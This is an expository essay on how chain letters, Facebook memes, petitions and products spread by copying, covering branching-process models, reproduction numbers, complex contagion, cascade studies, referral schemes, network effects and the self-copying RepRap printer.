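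Letters with the same features nearly always ended up on the same branch. One letter combined details from two distant branches, which suggests that its typist copied from two letters. Names and sums of money changed constantly, but the parts necessary for spreading the letter never changed. A letter that lost its request for copies would probably have stopped there and never reached a collector, so the survival of those parts doesn't show that readers preferred them.

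VanArsdale checked the tree against his larger archive and found it impressively accurate for closely related letters, but he disputes one of its main branches. Some letters have the title "With love all things are possible", and others have a title that tells the reader to kiss someone. On the tree, the Kiss letters descend from the Love letters. But VanArsdale has untitled letters from 1983 that are otherwise almost identical to both, so he thinks people added the two titles separately. This would be hard to detect with the compression method even if the sample included the untitled letters. The Kiss title has 61 characters and the Love title 35, so a Kiss letter would look more distant from the untitled parent than a Love letter would, just because its title is longer.

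Bennett and colleagues also use the sum of money received by General Walsh, by then called "Gene Welch", as evidence. It was $775,000 in the older letters, $7,755,000 in the Love letters and $7,755 in nearly all the Kiss letters, and that order requires the fewest changes. VanArsdale distrusts sums of money as evidence of descent because the same change can easily happen twice. His account seems more likely because he has the letters that would be the missing parent letters. If he is right, two different titles were each added to the same plain letter and both titled versions kept circulating after it disappeared, which is modest evidence that a cheerful title helps a letter spread.

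*Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), a blog post by a critic of such methods, objects more generally that compression picks up every kind of similarity, including features that two letters both kept from a remote ancestor. Only new features that letters share are evidence that they belong on the same branch. When the post redraws the similarity scores as a network, the result looks more like a net than a tree, though we would expect some of this if people combined letters. In *The Paper Chain Letter Archive*, VanArsdale offers over 170 letters of the same type to anyone with a rival method, so a larger test is possible.

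### Comparing phrases on Facebook

Facebook later provided a far larger collection. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied texts that users posted as status updates between April 2009 and October 2011. Status updates had no "share" button yet, so people copied and pasted the text or retyped it. The study covers 4,087 large memes, meaning here groups of similar texts, which together include more than 460 million posts.

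One of these texts declared that no one should die because they cannot afford health care, and asked readers who agreed to post it as their status for the rest of the day. People copied an early version more than 470,000 times. Overall, 89% of copies were exact and 11% introduced a change. Some people added "thinks that" to the front, so that the sentence began with their name, and others replaced "the rest of the day" with "the next 24 hours".

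These changes allowed Adamic and colleagues to compare phrases. For each four-word sequence, they looked at memes in which between 5% and 95% of the versions contained it. They divided the average number of copies of the versions with the phrase by the average for versions of the same meme without it. Versions with "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many copies on average as versions without it. The ratio was 2.59 for "please post this as" and 2.85 for "see how many people". They also looked at dares of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who care will". In the 144 memes with such a dare in at least one version, versions with "won't" followed by "will" averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 for versions overall.

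Comparing versions of the same meme largely rules out the possibility that "paste if you agree" only seems to work because it tends to appear on popular subjects. But nobody assigned the phrases at random. A phrase in the original had more time to spread than one added a month later, and the early health-care text already contained "please post this as". The people who add a phrase may also have more friends, or friends who copy more.

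Some versions of a message become much more common than others by luck alone. Adamic and colleagues compared their data with the *Yule process*, a simple model in which every post is equally likely to lead to a new copy and every copy has the same chance of containing a change. No version in the model is more appealing than any other, but versions that already have many copies produce more new ones. When changes are rare, the share of versions that reach at least y copies is about 1/y, so about one version in a thousand reaches 1,000 copies. The model predicts the distribution of copies well for most of the memes, so most differences in popularity can be explained without differences in wording. A single version that spreads widely by luck can also raise the average popularity of every phrase it contains.

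The published list also contains the phrases with the highest ratios, and the highest results in any large set of noisy comparisons tend to be overestimates. The four most widespread phrases are a fairer test, since Adamic and colleagues chose them because each appeared in more than 200 memes. All four were wordings of the copying instruction, such as "copy and paste this", and all had ratios above 1.4. The wording of a request likely makes some difference, but probably less than the figure of 2.84 suggests.

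The study provides little evidence about whether a text needs a request to spread. Adamic and colleagues found their texts by searching for words such as "copy", "paste" and "repost", so almost every text contained some kind of copying instruction. They also kept only memes with at least one version that reached 100 copies. This excluded most of the texts that nobody liked, so a phrase that helped the texts in the study may do nothing for a text people don't like.

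Different versions of the sentence also appealed to people with different politics. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative, people who posted the health-care versions averaged −0.87. Other users rewrote the sentence to attack "Obamacare", and those who posted that version averaged 0.96. Those who posted a joke version, about people who cannot afford a beer, averaged 0.22, near the middle. The jokes apparently depended on an audience that knew the original. Of the 61,979 users who posted a version that wasn't about health care, 93% had a friend who had already posted one that was.

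Useful phrases also moved between texts. In 102 of the 144 memes with the dare, the person who introduced it had used it before in another meme or had a friend who had. The most natural explanation is that they took it from there, though this isn't proven. Sometimes whole texts merged. Someone combined a message against bullying with an appeal about a sick child, and people made more than 10,000 exact copies of the result.

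Readers can add a copying instruction to a text after its author has shared it. A checker might approve an AI-generated message because it doesn't ask readers to pass it on, but any reader who has seen "paste if you agree" elsewhere can add that phrase. If people copy the altered version more often than the original, it may soon be the one most of them see.

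## When does copying by people keep going, and when does it die out?

Suppose a petition asks everyone who signs it to email it to 20 friends. Each email that a friend reads is an *exposure*, one occasion on which a person meets a copy and could copy it. The *adoption probability* is the chance that one exposure leads to a new copy, which here means that the friend signs and writes to 20 more people. (One signer's 20 emails count together as one copy.) Multiplying the number of exposures by the adoption probability gives the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new copies that one copy causes:

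R = exposures per copy × adoption probability

If 4% of recipients sign, R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The starter brings in 0.8 new signers on average, who bring in 0.64, who bring in 0.512, and so on. Counting the starter, the average total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. If 6% sign, R is 1.2, and each round is on average 20% larger than the one before. Round 50 then has about 9,100 new signers on average.

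These averages hide a lot of luck, because a petition that 6% of people would sign may happen to go first to 20 people who won't. A *branching process* is a probability model that includes such luck. In this model, each copy independently causes a random number of further copies. Let N be the number of emails per signer, p the adoption probability, and s the probability that a petition with one starter eventually dies out. It dies out only if each of the N recipients either refuses, which has probability 1 − p, or signs but starts a chain that dies out in turn, which has probability ps. Since the recipients decide independently,

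s = (1 − p + ps)^N

*A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (Rovira, 2026) uses the same equation for the early stage of a rumour, with N as the number of people a spreader meets. The equation always has the solution s = 1. If R is above 1, it also has a smaller solution, which is the correct one. With N = 20 and p = 0.06, R is 1.2 and the smaller solution is about 0.67, so about two-thirds of such petitions still die out. Most of the failures come early. About 29% of the petitions get no signature after the starter's, and 57% have ended by the fifth round.

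| Adoption probability | R | Average participants, counting the starter | Petitions that die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 | 2.5 | all |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5 | all |
| 4.9% | 0.98 | 50 | all |
| 6% | 1.2 | no limit | 67% |
| 10% | 2 | no limit | 18% |

When each copy leads to about one new copy on average (R ≈ 1), a slightly more persuasive design spreads much further. A phrase that persuades one more reader in a hundred to copy a chain letter can therefore determine which letter survives.

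The number of starters matters too. If ten people independently start a petition with an R of 1.2, the chance that all ten chains die out is only about 2%. Below the threshold, the total is proportional to the number of starters, and 1,000 starters with an R of 0.8 lead to about 5,000 participants. A checker who was sure of that R could estimate the number of copies.

How evenly people share also matters. Suppose one signer in ten writes to 200 people and the other nine write to nobody. The average is still 20 emails and R is still 1.2, but now about 97% of petitions die out, because most signers don't pass them on. The few that survive can grow very quickly.

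### Overlapping friends and changing texts

The simple model assumes that every email reaches someone new, which soon stops being true in a town of 10,000 people. If people ignore a second copy, a petition's R falls from 1.2 to 1 when one person in six has received it, because only five emails in six then reach someone new. By that point only about 100 people have signed.

Among friends, the overlap starts much earlier. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011) followed stories on the social news site Digg, some of which spread fast enough for one person to pass them to hundreds of others. They still reached only 0.1% of the network, partly because users' circles overlapped, so most people who knew of a story had seen it through several friends. But the overlap also lowered the threshold for spreading. Someone who ignores a story at first may share it after seeing it again.

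The two factors in the formula for R also affect each other. Zhou, Pei and colleagues found in *Realistic modelling of information spread using peer-to-peer diffusion patterns* (2020) that on LiveJournal, Weibo and Twitter, each follower of a highly connected account was less likely to repost. A post from an account with ten times as many followers therefore gets less than ten times as many reposts. The researchers speculate that followers see such an account's posts as old news, or follow too many busy accounts to respond to much.

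The raw data exaggerate this pattern because they leave out posts that nobody reposted. A post from an account with ten followers appears in the data only if at least one of them reposts it, so its recorded rate is at least 10%. For an account with 10,000 followers, the minimum is 0.01%. LiveJournal's records included posts that nobody reposted, so Zhou and colleagues could correct for them directly, but they had to estimate the correction for Weibo and Twitter. The pattern remained on all three sites after correction.

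Despite these complications, the branching process describes real *cascades*, meaning chains of copying with all their branches, fairly well. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, found that its assumptions approximately hold on Twitter. A version in which users have limited attention matched the data better than the more common version, in which each exposure has its own independent chance of leading to a copy.

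People also change what they copy. Suppose 4% of readers would sign a petition, but one signer in a hundred rewrites it into a version that 6% would sign. The original averages five participants, so somebody rewrites roughly one petition in 20. A third of the rewritten versions take off, so about 1.6% of all the petitions do. A checker who measured only the original would expect every petition to die out. Eletreby, Zhuang and colleagues (2019) analysed this kind of change mathematically and in simulations in *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks*. They found that standard models with a single unchanging version could accurately predict the threshold and final size of an outbreak, but were wrong about the probability that one would begin.

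### People who wait for others

Someone may forward a joke after seeing it once, but join a risky protest only after several friends have joined. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) calls the first kind of spread *simple contagion*, in which a single exposure is enough, and gives gossip, job advice and infectious diseases as examples. In *complex contagion*, people need reinforcement from several others before they act, especially if acting involves sacrifice or risk.

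Under complex contagion, the threshold becomes a minimum number of starters. Suppose that everyone in the town of 10,000 signs a petition if and only if they receive it from two different signers in the same round. One starter can never get a second signature, however appealing the petition is. If ten signers each email 20 random people, only about two people receive the petition twice or more, so the number of new signers shrinks. If 100 signers do the same, about 175 people receive it twice or more, and the number grows. The tipping point is a little over 50 signers.

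Golub (2020) finds the same contrast in a mathematical model, where simple contagions can persist from a very small start but complex ones need a critical mass. Complex contagions are also more fragile, since a slight increase in the number of immune people can make them collapse suddenly. Tight groups of friends send copies to the same people, which slows a simple contagion but helps a complex one. So a trial release to a few scattered strangers could make a design look harmless even though it would spread through a close community.

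*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) cites research in which political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources, while more ordinary content often spread after one exposure. Repetition by a single account does not seem to provide the same reinforcement. *Attentional DoS* (2026) examined more than 600,000 cascades on X in which accounts reposted the same post repeatedly. Readership depended on how many people the account usually reached, and more reposts did not by themselves bring more readers.

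A second exposure can even reduce the chance of copying. In Rovira's model, each hearing is another chance to check a rumour, so a person who hears it from j spreaders at about the same time believes it with probability p^j, where p is the probability of believing it after hearing it from one. If p is one half, hearing it from two people instead of one halves the chance that the listener passes it on. The repeated checking is an assumption, but it is plausible for false claims that are easy to look up.

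AI agents can also wait to share a post until enough of the accounts they follow have shared it. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how readily agents built on language models shared four political posts. When one of the two accounts an agent followed had shared a call to defund the police, the agent shared it 69% of the time. When one of three had, the figure fell to 23%. For all four posts, an agent that followed 20 accounts was likely to share only after about 30% of them had. In a random network where agents had two contacts on average, each new sharer of the most contagious post would lead an average of 0.79 others to share it. For the other three posts, the figure was between 0.03 and 0.33. Because all four figures are below 1, none of the posts would spread far from a single sharer in that network, though a post might spread further if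 a larger group shared it at the start.

### Four ways to ask on Facebook

Designs differ in how much they ask of people and in how awkward it is to refuse. Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, compared 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook from mid-2014 to early 2016, which more than 200 million people saw. They sorted them by *diffusion protocol*, the sequence of steps by which one participant brings in the next:

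- *Transient copy*: people press a button to reshare a post, which soon drops out of sight.
- *Persistent copy*: the copy stays visible, as when people add a sports team's frame to their profile picture.
- *Nomination*: participants complete a task and name friends who should do it next. In the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads to support the fight against a nerve disease.
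- *Volunteer*: participants ask who wants to join and then give each volunteer a task. In a music challenge, friends who liked a post each received a letter of the alphabet and posted about a musician whose name began with it.

| Protocol | Cascades | Exposures per adoption | Average delay | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient copy | 34 | 79.2 | 23 seconds | 0.64 |
| Persistent copy | 56 | 160 | 2.6 minutes | 0.63 |
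| Nomination | 5 | 5.84 | 12.3 hours | 0.82 |
| Volunteer | 3 | 51.7 | 3.6 hours | 0.75 |

A nomination was nearly 14 times as likely to succeed per exposure as a reshared post, even though pouring ice water over yourself takes far more effort than clicking a button. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to social pressure. If a friend names you in public and you do nothing, you lose face, but nobody notices if you don't reshare a picture. This pressure works only if nearly everyone approves of the task, and the usual form of the Ice Bucket Challenge let people donate money instead. Challengers also lose face if all their friends ignore them, which may be why such cascades are rare.

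The protocols that took more effort had smaller audiences, but made up for this because people in those audiences were more likely to adopt them. They also depended less on well-connected accounts. The most connected 1% of users and pages accounted for 37.3% of shares in persistent copy cascades, 13.7% in transient ones, and 3.3% in nomination cascades.

Some of this trade-off may come from leaving small cascades out of the study. A cascade with few exposures and a low adoption probability stays small, so it wouldn't have been included. Among very large cascades, a low value of one factor has to come with a high value of the other, even if the two are unrelated among cascades in general. The explanation about losing face is still convincing, but the sample contains only five nomination cascades, all of them successes.

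The prediction scores measure how well a computer program could tell which of two people who had both seen a cascade took part in it. The program used facts such as their ages, locations and mutual friends. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.63 or 0.64, the program could only weakly predict who would reshare a post or add a frame, while nominations were much more predictable. R can therefore be fairly precise for a whole population even when it is very uncertain whether any one reader will take part.

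Cheng and colleagues also looked for complex contagion. People were less likely to adopt after two exposures than after one in every transient copy cascade and all but one nomination cascade, but more likely to in every volunteer cascade and all but two persistent copy cascades. It makes sense that people would wait to see whether other fans were adding a team's frame before adding it themselves.

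Another explanation is that people who see a design repeatedly may be easier to persuade in the first place. *Social Physics* (2026) notes that simple and complex contagion can happen at the same time and that suitable methods are needed to tell them apart. *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (2026) refers in its title to a statistical trap in which pooled data show a pattern that is missing from every group within them. Suppose each exposure to a team's frame persuades 20% of fans and 1% of everyone else, no matter how many exposures came before. If 100 fans and 900 others see it once, 29 of the 1,000 adopt it, or 2.9%. Fans have more fans among their friends, so the people who see it a second time might be 90 fans and 110 others. About 19 of those 200 adopt it, or 9.6%. The second exposure looks three times as persuasive as the first,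 although no individual became more likely to adopt the frame.

### A reproduction number of 1.8

The best-known result of the Facebook study is that the reproduction number was close to 1.8 in all 98 cascades, whatever the protocol. This figure counts only participants who had at least one follower, meaning someone who joined because of them, so it is not the average for all participants. If every copy led to 1.8 more, a single post would pass eight billion copies in fewer than 40 rounds.

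For example, Ann starts a cascade that ends at five people. Ben and Carla join because of Ann, and Dev and Eve join because of Ben. Ann and Ben have two followers each, so the average among people with followers is 2. The average over all five people is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.8.

The same holds for every finished tree. Each participant except the starter joined because of exactly one other person, so n participants have n − 1 followers in total. The average is therefore (n − 1) ÷ n followers per participant, which is below 1 however large the tree grew. For a million participants, it is 0.999999.

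In a large cascade, the average number of followers across all participants is almost exactly 1, so an average of 1.8 among those with followers means that about 56% of participants (1 ÷ 1.8) had at least one. An ordinary branching process gives a similar figure. If every signer writes to 20 people and 5% of them sign, 64% of signers have at least one follower, and those signers average 1.56. Somewhat more variation in how much signers share would raise that average to 1.8. The share of participants with followers was mildly surprising in being so similar for picture frames and buckets of ice water, but we can infer little from it about how fast the cascades grew.

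The average over everyone doesn't show the early growth either. A cascade can start with an R of 3 and end because it runs out of people, and its final average will still be just under 1. Following R over time requires comparing each round with the next. *Social influence aggregation on Weibo* did this for 40 cascades that continued for several rounds. The first posters' large audiences produced 1,975 direct reposts, an average of 49.4 per poster. The next four rounds produced 1,019, 330, 131 and 80. After the first posters, participants averaged 0.52, 0.32, 0.40, 0.61 and 0.34 new reposts each in successive rounds. These cascades were shrinking from the second round on, so their size isn't evidence that R was ever above 1 for ordinary participants.

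Long chains of sharing exist but are uncommon. Messy Matters' *This is Viral* describes a study that traced more than a billion news stories, pictures and videos on Twitter and found only hundreds that were truly viral. The study also found a continuous range of mixtures between viral spread and simple broadcasts from one popular account.

Cheng and colleagues did find good support for branching processes in general. They generated artificial pieces of cascades up to three steps deep and trained a program to distinguish them from real ones. When every artificial participant asked the same number of people and each person agreed with the same probability, the program scored between 0.68 and 0.90, so it could spot the fakes fairly easily. When the artificial participants had the same spread of follower numbers as the real ones, the scores fell to between 0.53 and 0.58. Modelling how unevenly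 people share evidently makes artificial cascades much more realistic than using only the average.

### Petitions hundreds of steps deep

Some chains look nothing like the model's predictions. An email petition against the Iraq war circulated in 2002 and 2003. Each signer added their name to the end of the list before forwarding it, so every copy recorded the path it had taken. If two copies share their first 200 names and then differ, the petition split after the 200th signer.

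In *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data* (2008), Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg found 637 different copies of a chain letter that people had posted on public mailing lists. Some signers had rearranged or altered the names, so the lists didn't fit together perfectly, and the researchers discarded the connections with the least support. The resulting tree of 18,119 people was narrow and deep, with a median distance of 288 steps from the starter and never more than 82 people at the same distance. Over 94% of the signers had exactly one follower.

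Their first simulation, on a network of 4.4 million LiveJournal users, produced trees with a median depth of only five steps and a width of more than 9,000. To get long, narrow trees, they changed the simulation so that people answered after very different delays and signed the longest list they had received by then, and many replied to everyone on the email instead of forwarding it to their own friends. This worked best when about 95% of participants replied to the group and 22% posted their copy in public. The 22% figure is hard to accept, because only 620 of the 18,119 signers in the real tree (3.4%) had posted their copy, and even that share is probably too high, since signers who posted were more likely to be in the tree.

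Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Using selection bias to explain the observed structure of Internet diffusions*, showed that an ordinary branching process can produce the same shape if one allows for how the researchers observed it. They simulated a second petition that Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg had collected, supporting National Public Radio, using a part of its tree with 2,442 people. Each simulated signer wrote to 30 people, each of whom signed with a probability that set R at 2,441 ÷ 2,442. They then revealed only about 70 randomly chosen signers and their paths back to the starter, and kept the result only if the visible tree was about as large as the real one. The 10,000 trees they kept resembled the real petition's tree in depth, width and numbers of followers.

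The trees look narrow because so few people post their copies. A signer with three followers appears to have only one unless at least two of the three branches contain somebody who posted. In the simulations, some signers had as many as eight followers, but nearly all signers appeared to have one. Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell (2011), in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, later proved that this part of the explanation doesn't need a branching process. If there is a fixed limit on followers per person and posting is rare enough, nearly everyone in the visible tree of a large petition will appear to have one follower.

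The depth comes from selecting large trees with an R close to 1. Such petitions grow slowly, and a typical participant's distance from the starter increases roughly with the square root of the total number of participants. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that the Iraq petition had about 173,000 signers, most of them unobserved. The square root of that is about 416, the same order of magnitude as the median distance of 288. Golub and Jackson's account therefore seems better than the original one because it needs fewer special assumptions about how people answer email, though it doesn't rule out group replies.

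The estimate of 173,000 signers depends on how often people posted their copies. Among visible signers who had followers, about one in 280 had posted one, and dividing the 620 known posters by that rate gives the estimate. If people decide independently whether to post, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the true number. But they probably don't, because friends often belong to the same mailing list. Far from the ends of the visible branches, the posting rate was only about a third as high, and using that rate would give roughly 500,000 signers.

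Kleinberg and colleagues also counted the addressees of 147 petition emails and found an average of 20.37. With 173,000 signers, that makes about 3.5 million emails, of which 4.9% led to a signature. This percentage is just 1 ÷ 20.37. Any large finished petition with the same number of emails per signer would give the same figure, so it is not a measurement of the adoption probability.

The shape of the tree doesn't help either. In the simple model, a finished petition with n signers always has n − 1 acceptances and Nn − (n − 1) refusals, however they are arranged. So the probability of every tree of that size includes the same factor, p^(n − 1) × (1 − p)^(Nn − n + 1). Changing p from 4% to 6% makes large trees far more common, but it doesn't change how likely each shape is among trees of the same size.

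Knowing how many petitions failed would help us estimate the adoption probability, p. If each signer sends 20 emails, about one petition in 40 reaches 1,000 signers when p is 5%, but the chance is far below one in a billion when p is 4%. Someone who knew that 40 similar petitions had started and one had reached 1,000 signers could therefore learn a good deal about p. However, failed petitions are hard to find because they leave few copies.

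## How do products and machines reward people for reproducing them?

Few people will write to 20 friends about a petition, because it takes effort and they get nothing for it. A company that wants its product to spread can do this work for its users or pay them to do it. It can also build a product that becomes more useful to each user as their friends join. For an online service, a copy is one person's account, so R is the average number of new accounts that each account brings in.

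### An advertisement in every email

Hotmail, a free web-based email service, opened on 4 July 1996. *Viral Marketing phenomenon explained* (Jurvetson and Draper, 1997) describes how Draper, one of Hotmail's investors, suggested ending every outgoing message with "P.S. Get your free email at Hotmail". The idea was contentious because users might object to an advertisement in their private messages. Hotmail kept the line but removed the "P.S." and clearly separated the advertisement from the message.

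Suppose a user emails a friend about dinner. Hotmail adds its line, and the friend learns that the service is free and that someone they know uses it. If the friend opens an account, their emails carry the line too. A user who writes to 40 different people, 3% of whom join, has an R of 1.2 without trying to recruit anyone.

Jurvetson and Draper claim that Hotmail gained over 12 million subscribers in its first year and a half, which seems slightly high. On 31 December 1997, almost exactly 18 months after the launch, Microsoft (1997) announced that it had bought Hotmail and put the membership at more than 9 million. Mother Jones' *Hotmail Corp* (1998) reports more than 10 million active subscribers by February, with 70,000 people joining every day. At that rate, growing from 9 to 12 million takes about six weeks, so the investors were either off by a few weeks or counting abandoned accounts.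 They also say that Hotmail spent less than $500,000 on marketing. *The Dynamics of Viral Marketing* (Leskovec, Adamic and Huberman, 2007) gives $50,000, probably because a zero was omitted by mistake.

Jurvetson and Draper say that membership doubled every month at first, but growth later slowed. Microsoft (1999) reported more than 30 million active members in February 1999, which means that membership was by then taking about eight months to double. The line at the bottom of an email could not recruit readers who already had an account.

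It is harder to say how much of the growth the line caused, since a free account that works on any computer is worth having anyway. Jurvetson and Draper note that "Free Email" buttons on busy websites brought in very few subscribers by comparison. They also noticed that after the first user from a university town signed up, many others from the same place soon followed, as we would expect if users recruited their friends. But students at one university have similar needs and read the same newspapers, so they might have joined around the same time without influencing each other.

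### Testing the features at random

A product can look contagious even when nobody influences anybody, because fans tend to have other fans as friends. Suppose one person in ten is a film fan, one fan in ten installs a new film app, and nobody else does. Then 1% of the population installs the app. But if half of a fan's friends are also fans, 5% of each user's friends install it, five times the overall rate.

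A randomised trial can separate the effect of a film app's notices from the effect of friends sharing a taste for films. If researchers randomly choose which users get a version of the app that notifies their friends, the two groups' friends will like films equally on average. Any large difference in how many friends install the app must then come from the notices.

Aral and Walker (2011), in *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design*, ran such a trial on Facebook with a real app for sharing opinions about films. They recruited 9,687 users through advertisements and followed them and their 1.4 million friends for 44 days. The app assigned each user at random to one of three versions:

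- 405 users had a version with no way of contacting friends.
- 4,600 users had automatic notices. When they reviewed a film or named a favourite, the app told a random selection of their friends.
- 4,682 users had the same notices and could also send personal invitations to friends they chose.

Friends of users with automatic notices installed the app at a rate 246% higher than friends of users with the plain version. Adding invitations raised the difference to 344%. Each invitation was much more likely than a notice to lead to an installation, since 160 invitations led to 16 installations (10%), while 69,980 notices led to 666 (about 1%). But notices required no effort from users, so there were over 400 times as many.

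The notices clearly helped, but the size of their effect over the plain version is very uncertain, since the standard error on the 246% is 118 percentage points. The app's developer kept the group without notices small, fearing that a larger one would stunt the app's growth. Roughly four friends of the 405 users in that group joined, an average of about 0.01 per user.

The success rate of invitations is also hard to interpret, because the lottery determined who could send them but the senders chose who received them, and presumably chose friends who liked films. An invitation to a random friend might succeed much less than 10% of the time. Invitations also can't directly explain why the third group did better than the second. The third group brought in roughly 140 more friends than it would have at the second group's rate, but only 16 people joined by clicking on an invitation. Aral and Walker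 found that the third group used the app more, which also produced more notices. They argue that people used it more because more of their friends had joined.

Together, the two features multiplied R several times over, but each user still brought in only about 0.1 friends during the trial, far below the threshold of 1. If R stays at 0.1, 100 users recruited by advertising lead to about 11 more, and then the chain ends.

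### Paying for recruits

Dropbox, an online file storage service, gave each user a personal link to send to friends. If a friend signed up through it, both got extra storage space. Kalzumeus' *Dropbox Style Two Sided Sharing Incentives* (2010), a blog post, calls this two-sided reward the scheme's most important feature, because the friend gets a better deal than by signing up alone. Earning a commission on a friend gives someone a reason to exaggerate. The two-sided reward makes the request less awkward because the user is also giving the friend free storage.

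In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Dropbox ft. Drew Houston*, Houston says he took the idea for Dropbox's referral scheme from PayPal, which gave people $5 for signing up. He had misremembered the offer as paying both the referrer and the new user. He recalls that Dropbox went from 100,000 to 200,000 users in the first ten days, and his co-founder Arash Ferdowsi says the scheme roughly doubled the growth rate overnight. In a 2010 presentation, Houston gave a lower figure, a lasting 60% increase in sign-ups.

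The ten days can't have been typical. If Dropbox had kept doubling that fast, it would have passed 3 million users within another 40 days, but it didn't reach that number until 2009. It had also recently opened to the public after building up a waiting list of at least 85,000 people, many of whom would probably have joined without a reward. The 60% figure seems the most reliable of the three, although it also comes from the company and lacks a control group.

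Rewarding both the sender and the recipient of a recommendation doesn't guarantee that a product will spread. Leskovec and colleagues studied a large online retailer that let customers email recommendations to friends whenever they bought a book, film or music album. The first friend to buy the item through the email got 10% off, and the sender got a 10% credit. The data covered 15.6 million recommendations among 3.9 million people from June 2001 to May 2003. On average, it took 69 recommendations to sell a book, 108 to sell a DVD and 136 to sell a music album.

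Most chains stopped almost at once. Leskovec and colleagues report how many recommendations people sent at each step of a chain, and how likely a recipient was to buy the item and recommend it in turn. Multiplying the two gives the number of new senders per sender:

| Position of sender | Recommendations sent | Chance that a recipient buys and recommends | New senders per sender |
|---|---|---|---|
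| Start of chain | 1.99 | 0.69% | 0.014 |
| One step on | 5.34 | 1.49% | 0.08 |
| Two steps on | 24.43 | 1.15% | 0.28 |
| Three steps on | 72.79 | 0.82% | 0.60 |

Only about one starter in 70 led to another sender. The figures are higher further along the chains, because only chains for very heavily recommended products got that far, but they still stay below 1. The number of people taking part grew by a steady 165,000 a month rather than accelerating as an epidemic would. Of all senders, 94% made their first recommendation without having received one.

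The reward did produce many recommendations for DVDs, which accounted for over half of the total. DVD buyers who wanted a discount went to websites where strangers would send them a recommendation. One group of 1,874 fans of Japanese animation exchanged more than 3 million, or about 1,600 each. These emails were more a way to pass on the discount than to share enthusiasm for a film. Among book buyers who received at least ten recommendations from the same person, the chance of buying eventually fell to about half its original level. Leskovec and colleagues warn that rewarding people too much for recommending things could weaken the trust that makes recommendations work.

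The study can't show what the discount achieved overall, because the retailer offered it to every customer. It does suggest some reasons Dropbox did better. The retailer's customers had to recommend a book when they bought it, usually before reading it, whereas Dropbox users already knew whether the service worked. The retailer also rewarded only the first friend to buy.

### When each user makes the next one better off

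Some products reward recruiting without any payment. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, give the example of the telephone, which is more useful to its owner when more people have one. Jurvetson and Draper mention ICQ, an early messaging program that worked only if both people had installed it, so subscribers emailed their friends asking them to install it.

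The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs worked out the consequences in 1974, in a model that Schmalensee (2011) explains in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*. Let f be the fraction of the population that subscribes to a service, p its monthly price, and w the amount a given person would pay per month if everyone subscribed. When a fraction f subscribes, the service is worth f × w to that person, who subscribes if f × w is at least p.

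Suppose a service costs $16 and is worth w × f to each person, where f is the fraction of the population that subscribes and w is spread evenly across people from $0 to $100. If half the population subscribes, the service is worth at least $16 to anyone whose w is at least $32, so 68% of people want it. In general, the fraction who want it is 1 − 0.16/f, or zero if f is below 0.16. The number of subscribers stays constant when that fraction equals f, which happens at 20% and 80%. It also stays constant at zero, since nobody wants to be the only subscriber.

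The tipping point is 20%. If 25% of people subscribe, 36% will want to, then 56%, then 71%, and the total settles at 80%. If 19% subscribe, only 16% will want to continue, and after that nobody will. Above $25 a month, the service can't keep any subscribers. At $30, even if everyone started with a subscription, the 30% who valued it least would leave. That would make the service less useful to the others, who would gradually leave too.

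R for this kind of product depends on how many people already have it. The same service at the same price can shrink in one town and spread in another where more people already have it. Rohlfs suggested getting past the tipping point by giving the service free to a carefully chosen group, or by starting with a low price and raising it later. The choice of group matters because people care mostly about whether their own friends have joined. A few hundred users at one college can be enough, while the same number scattered across a country would be useless to each other. Schmalensee points out that Facebook launched this way, one university at a time, and later overtook MySpace, which had started with more users.

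### A printer that makes printer parts

RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects out of melted plastic, including many of the parts for another RepRap. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) describe it as an assisted replicator, because people have to buy the remaining parts and assemble the printer.

Adrian Bowyer intended from the start for RepRap, his 3D printer, to reward people for reproducing it. As Jones and colleagues explain, researchers usually try to make artificial replicators as self-sufficient as possible, but nearly every living species depends on others. Clover, for example, needs bees to carry its pollen and rewards them with nectar. RepRap would depend on people in a similar way. Machines can make accurate parts all day but are clumsy at assembly, so the printer would make parts for new printers and people, who are good with their hands, would assemble them.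 In return, people could use the printer to make other useful things when it wasn't making parts for its successors.

Following this reasoning, Bowyer's team ruled out any process that needed a laser, because lasers are expensive and a printer is unlikely to be able to make one. Any part that RepRap couldn't print had to be cheap and available worldwide, so that people could reproduce the machine more easily and would be more likely to do so. The team also gave away the plans under an open-source licence, arguing that charging for them would lead to fewer copies, just as a clover plant that charged for its genes would leave fewer descendants.

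Sells, Smith and colleagues say in a book chapter, also titled *RepRap*, that the team designed the machine to make most of its own parts. Early versions printed about half of them, not counting nuts and bolts. That share overstates the printer's independence, because a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor. The motors and electronics, which are much harder to make, all came from factories.

The comparison with bees is also imperfect. A bee spreads pollen on the same visits that provide it with nectar, but a RepRap owner benefits from their own printer and gains little by printing parts for a stranger unless the stranger pays or is likely to return the favour. The benefits therefore give people a stronger reason to build a RepRap than to help someone else build one.

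In an early version of their paper, Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 2,500 machines after a year and a half. In the published version, they estimated about 4,500 after two and a half years. Growing from one machine to 2,500 takes more than eleven doublings, but the number did not double in the following year. The estimates are rough, but growth had clearly slowed.

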